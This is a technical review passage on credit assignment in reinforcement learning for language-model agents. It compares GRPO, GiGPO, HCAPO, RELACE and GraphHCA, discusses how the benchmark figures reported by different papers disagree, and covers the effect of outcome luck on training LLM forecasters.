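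### Attempts at the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of G attempts and gives attempt i the advantage

A(i) = (R(i) − μ) / σ

where R(i) is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, every step of the attempt gets the same advantage.

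A leave-one-out baseline, which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, subtracts the mean reward of the other G − 1 attempts and so adds no bias. GRPO's mean includes the attempt's own reward, but this only shrinks the signal:

R(i) − μ = (1 − 1/G) · (R(i) − mean of the others)

With eight attempts, subtracting the group mean μ gives 7/8 of the leave-one-out signal. Dividing by the standard deviation σ has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, σ is about 0.22 for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time and 0.5 for one it solves half of the time. The division therefore scales up the harder prompt's signal about 2.3 times as much as the easier prompt's.

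Both baselines adjust for the prompt's difficulty, so a success counts for more on a prompt where most attempts fail than on one where most succeed. They don't remove luck within an attempt. Suppose two attempts follow the same plan, but a server failure ruins one. The rewards are 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the two texts were identical up to the failure, the updates on that shared text would cancel. Usually the wording differs, so the model shifts towards the wording of the lucky attempt.

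Larger groups don't solve this. If eight attempts follow the same good plan and one hits the failure, the unlucky attempt gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The group mean accounts for the failure only if all the attempts encounter it, as in Sakib's experiment with shared faults.

Over many groups, random failures weaken the signal without reversing it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average difference between the advantages of good and bad attempts under GRPO:

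gap = (1 − δFN − δFP) / σ

Here δFN is the share of good attempts that get a reward of 0, and δFP is the share of bad attempts that get a reward of 1. If half of all attempts are good and failures ruin 20% of the good ones, the gap falls from 2 to 1.63. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse final policy, and corrects the update using estimates of how often rewards flip. When the noise came from an existing reward model, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks and 1.5 on coding tasks. This kind of correction restores the average signal but can't identify which attempts were unlucky.

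### Steps from the same state

An agent may take 30 steps in a household task, some useful and some not, and GRPO credits them all equally. Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO; Feng et al., 2025) also compares individual steps. It finds states that several attempts reached, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares the discounted returns that followed each action there. An action's step advantage is its return minus the mean for that state, divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the GRPO advantage.

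The mean return for a state is a small-sample estimate of V(s), so like any state baseline, it does not remove luck that comes after the state. If an agent presses the same button on the same checkout page in two attempts and gets a server error in only one, the step advantages are again +1 and −1.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, raise two further problems. With few attempts, a rare action that happened to turn out well can get a disproportionately large advantage. Also, two states that look the same to the agent may differ in ways it can't see. A state visited only once across all attempts has no other visit to compare against.

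### HCAPO: scoring actions again with the outcome in the prompt

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to estimate how likely each action was in hindsight. The learner adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability that the model now assigns to each action it took:

1. The action's hindsight score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, raised to the power 1/5.
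2. The learner divides this score by the average score of all steps in the attempt, and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. It multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio and standardises the products across the group.
4. It sets negative values in successful attempts to zero and adds the rest to the GRPO advantage.

The model only has to score existing text, which took about 8.3% of training time.

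The result is not a true hindsight ratio, because it doesn't divide by the policy's probability of the same action. Tan and colleagues justify their denominator by noting that an action's hindsight probability, averaged over all outcomes, equals its probability under the policy. But their denominator averages over many actions under a single outcome.

The substitution can reverse which of two actions gets more credit. Suppose an attempt has two steps, each a single token. The first was the only action available, so its probability is 1 with or without the outcome, and its true ratio is 1. The second had a probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.5 given the outcome, so its true ratio is 2. HCAPO's scores are 1 and 0.87, which become ratios of 1.07 and 0.93, so the forced first action gets more credit than the second.

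HCAPO would count an action's effect twice even if its ratio were exact, because it applies the ratio only to the action taken. The formula of Harutyunyan and colleagues instead averages over all episodes from a state, including those with other actions. Suppose the agent chooses A and B equally often, and A leads to success 80% of the time and B 40%. The exact ratios are 1.33 and 0.67, so the average credit is 0.8 × 1.33 = 1.07 for A and 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27 for B. This ranks the actions correctly but makes the difference in credit 0.8 instead of 0.4.

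HCAPO also can't correct for bad luck in a failed attempt. The attempt's reward is 0, so multiplying it by any ratio still gives 0. After standardisation, the steps before a server failure get negative credit, just as they do in GRPO.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two benchmarks that reward only the final result. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and WebShop is a simulated online shop with up to 15. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. Sharing credit between neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. On seven question-answering datasets that require searching, HCAPO averaged 48.3%, against 47.2% for GiGPO.

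In their main ablation, on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues raised the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the success rate rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%. The term therefore helps, but hindsight may not be the reason, because the term also contains a discount of 0.95 per step. Over eight steps, the discount changes the credit by a factor of 1.5, as much as moving the ratio across its whole permitted range would. The discount favours attempts that finish sooner, which may partly explain why HCAPO's WebShop attempts took about 5.8 steps and GRPO's about 7.8. Tan and colleagues report no version that keeps the discount and sets every ratio to 1.

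### RELACE: scoring with and without the outcome

Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method, RELACE, corrects HCAPO's denominator. It scores each action twice, once in its original context and once with the attempt's final observation added, and divides the second score by the first. In the two-step example, with the same power of 1/5, the ratio is 1 for the forced action and 1.15 for the informative action. Dividing each ratio by the attempt's average gives weights of 0.93 and 1.07, so the informative action now gets more credit. The learner multiplies discounted returns by these weights and compares the results among steps from the same state, as in GiGPO.

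Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their scores as practical proxies rather than exact hindsight probabilities, and say they measure relevance rather than causal contribution. Their training logs support this caution. Knowing the outcome should on average make the actions taken easier to predict, but the scores were lower with the outcome included. The mean score with the outcome was 0.28 over the first 50 training steps and 0.69 over the last 50 of 200, while the mean action score, apparently the one without the outcome, was 0.92 in both periods. The added text probably makes the prompt unfamiliar to the model, a problem Tan and colleagues acknowledge for HCAPO. Dividing by the attempt's average removes the overall shift but not any distortion that differs between actions.

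An ablation on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared four ways of weighting the returns:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No hindsight weights (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| Score with the outcome only | 75.8% |
| Full ratio on the action's return, none on the returns it is compared with | 60.9% |
| Full ratio on both (RELACE) | 79.4% |

Weighting only one side of the comparison seriously hurt performance. The other differences are modest relative to the standard deviations across runs, which were 2.3 points for GiGPO and 2.7 for RELACE. RELACE's advantage was clearer early in training. After 50 steps, it succeeded in 39.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 23.7% for GiGPO.

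RELACE has the same difficulty with bad luck as HCAPO. Its final observation could show that a server failed, but the reward of 0 removes any information the ratio might carry.

### GraphHCA: a ratio from counted successes

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) computes hindsight credit without getting probabilities from the model. When the outcome is either success or failure, Bayes' rule again gives the hindsight ratio for success as P(success|s,a) / P(success|s). In a deterministic environment, taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. If success also depends only on the current state, the ratio becomes Φ(s′)/Φ(s), where Φ is the probability of success from a state. The step's credit is the logarithm of this ratio, log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s).

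To estimate Φ, the learner merges identical states from eight attempts into one graph. Goal states have a value of 1 and failure states 0. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each occurred. The learner repeats this calculation until the values converge, which the factor of 0.95 guarantees. It raises any value below 0.01 to 0.01 before taking the logarithm. It then standardises the credits of all steps that left the same state and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

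Under its assumptions, the formula gives a true hindsight ratio, though the factor of 0.95 and the small number of attempts make the estimate approximate. Zhu and colleagues note that Φ is also the ordinary value function for a reward of 1 at success. Standardising within a state cancels log Φ(s), so the method ranks actions by the value of the state they lead to. In practice, the method is a critic whose values are estimated by counting outcomes rather than by training a network.

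In an environment with chance, using the state that actually followed would make the credit depend on the luck of the transition again, and the logarithm would add a bias. Suppose action A completes the task 80% of the time and otherwise hits a fatal server error, a state valued at 0.01, while B always leads to a state from which half of all attempts succeed. A is better, but its average log value is 0.8 × log 1 + 0.2 × log 0.01 = −0.92, and B's is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the step credit favours B. The GRPO term would favour A.

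On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA reached 95.7%, against 71.1% for GRPO in the same comparison. With the step credit alone, it reached 92.5%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as images, GraphHCA solved 84.0% of levels, GiGPO 79.0% and GRPO 71.1%. The graph calculations took 0.14 seconds per training iteration, about 0.06% of the iteration's total time.

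Another ablation concerns luck from the agent's own later choices. Replacing the average over following states with the best of them lowered ALFWorld success from 95.7% to 90.1%. One attempt may find a quick route to the goal from a state where most attempts fail, so using the best case can overstate that state's value. The best-case version behaves much like GraphGPO, an earlier method that scores steps by their distance to the goal and reached 91.0%.

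### How far the benchmark results agree

All three papers used ALFWorld and WebShop with the same models, but their figures for the same baselines differ. These are the success rates in percent:

| Method | Figures from | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | Tan and colleagues | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| Leave-one-out | Tan and colleagues | 69.7 | 75.5 | 52.1 | 65.7 |
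| GRPO | Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GRPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO | Zhu and colleagues | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GiGPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| HCAPO | all three | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
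| GraphHCA | Zhu and colleagues | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

On WebShop with the smaller model, GRPO's success rate ranges from 56.8% to 71.4%. That spread is larger than HCAPO's reported improvement of 11.7 points, and HCAPO, which was meant to improve on GRPO, falls below the highest GRPO figure. The same is true of the larger model in both later papers. On ALFWorld, the step-level methods beat GRPO in every comparison, so the benefit of crediting individual steps seems well supported there. The benefit of adding hindsight, compared with GiGPO, is much less certain. In Tan and colleagues' table, PPO with a critic also beat GRPO with the larger model, which weakens the case that critics are unsuitable for these tasks.

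None of the three papers reports a test with added environmental randomness. Their tasks are difficult because the agent gets one reward for many steps. The results therefore don't show whether any of these methods would reduce the penalty an agent receives for a server failure.

### When an event happens only once

A server that fails during one attempt may work during the next, so that kind of luck eventually averages out over more attempts. When a language model learns to forecast real events, repeating a forecast doesn't average out the luck in the event's outcome, because each event has only one outcome.

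Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6, and two attempts to forecast it give 0.9 and 0.6. The reward is −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. This is the negative of the Brier score, and its average is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward for 0.9 | Reward for 0.6 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9, also divided by σ |
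|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| occurs | 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.16 | +0.075 | +1 |
| does not occur | 0.4 | −0.81 | −0.36 | −0.225 | −1 |
| average | | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.045 | +0.2 |

The forecast of 0.6 is better on average, but if the event occurs, 0.9 scores higher. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove this error, because the outcome changes which forecast scores higher, as in the coin bet. Sampling more forecasts doesn't help, since they are all scored against the same outcome. Training on the question again pushes the model towards 0.9 again, and with enough repetition its forecast will approach 1.

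Only different questions can average out this luck. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that REINFORCE remains unbiased when the noise in its rewards averages zero. The outcome of a new question meets this condition, but an outcome the model has already trained on doesn't, because its noise is the same each time. This can take many questions. For the average difference in reward between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 to be twice its standard error, the learner needs about 43 separate events with a probability of 0.6. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6, it needs about 380.

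Dividing by σ causes a further problem, shown in the last column of the table. It makes both outcomes count equally, although a stated confidence of 0.9 loses three times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right. The average advantage of 0.9 therefore becomes positive, and in this example standard GRPO would train the model to be overconfident even with unlimited questions.

### Training forecasters on resolved questions

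Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, observed this overconfidence in practice. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and received the negative Brier score as its reward. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division by σ. Many of the forecasts under standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. Consistent with the calculation above, Turtel and colleagues explain that the scaling hides how large the penalty for a confident mistake is.

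They showed the model each question only once, in chronological order. Repeating questions led to severe overfitting, and in their words the model "learns the future".

Their best result came from ReMax, which subtracts a baseline without dividing by σ, after they had added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested it on 1,265 later questions and took the median of seven forecasts for each. The measure is the average squared error, with 0.25 for a missing answer, so lower is better:

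| Forecaster | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Training clearly improved the model, so a large set of questions can provide a useful signal despite the noise. The market was still much more accurate than the model.

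*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) tested how random outcomes affect GRPO training. The noise was harmful in most cases, and the model rarely did better than one rewarded only for answering in the right format.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent that searches for its own evidence. They used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with eight attempts per question and a single pass through the data. Filters removed information published after the forecast date. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the agent learned to search less often. They report that the agent had a lower squared error than every frontier model they tested, at 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is negligible on 265 questions, and answering 50% every time would have done better than both models, with an error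 of 0.25. The market price, which the models couldn't see, scored 0.189.

Training on questions that are still open prevents the agent from looking up the answer. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the agent forecasts such questions and gets its reward once they resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on 680 questions that resolved only later, with four attempts each. It uses rubrics, which are written criteria for judging a response. A rubric can reward sound reasoning that led to an unlucky forecast, but *FutureWorld* includes the objection that rubrics train the model on something other than forecasting accuracy. Rewarding outcomes is also risky, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward for one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

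The survey also discusses using market prices as a training target. Like a critic, a price replaces the single outcome with an estimate of the average over outcomes. Suppose the event's true probability is 0.6 and the market price matches it. Penalizing forecasts by their squared distance from the price gives a forecast of 0.6 a score of 0 and a forecast of 0.9 a score of −0.09. This difference equals the true average difference, without the luck of a single outcome. But prices can be wrong because of thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes, as the survey notes. If the price were 0.8 instead, the forecast of 0.9 would score −0.01 and the forecast of 0.6 would score −0.04, so the model would learn the wrong answer whether or not the event occurred.
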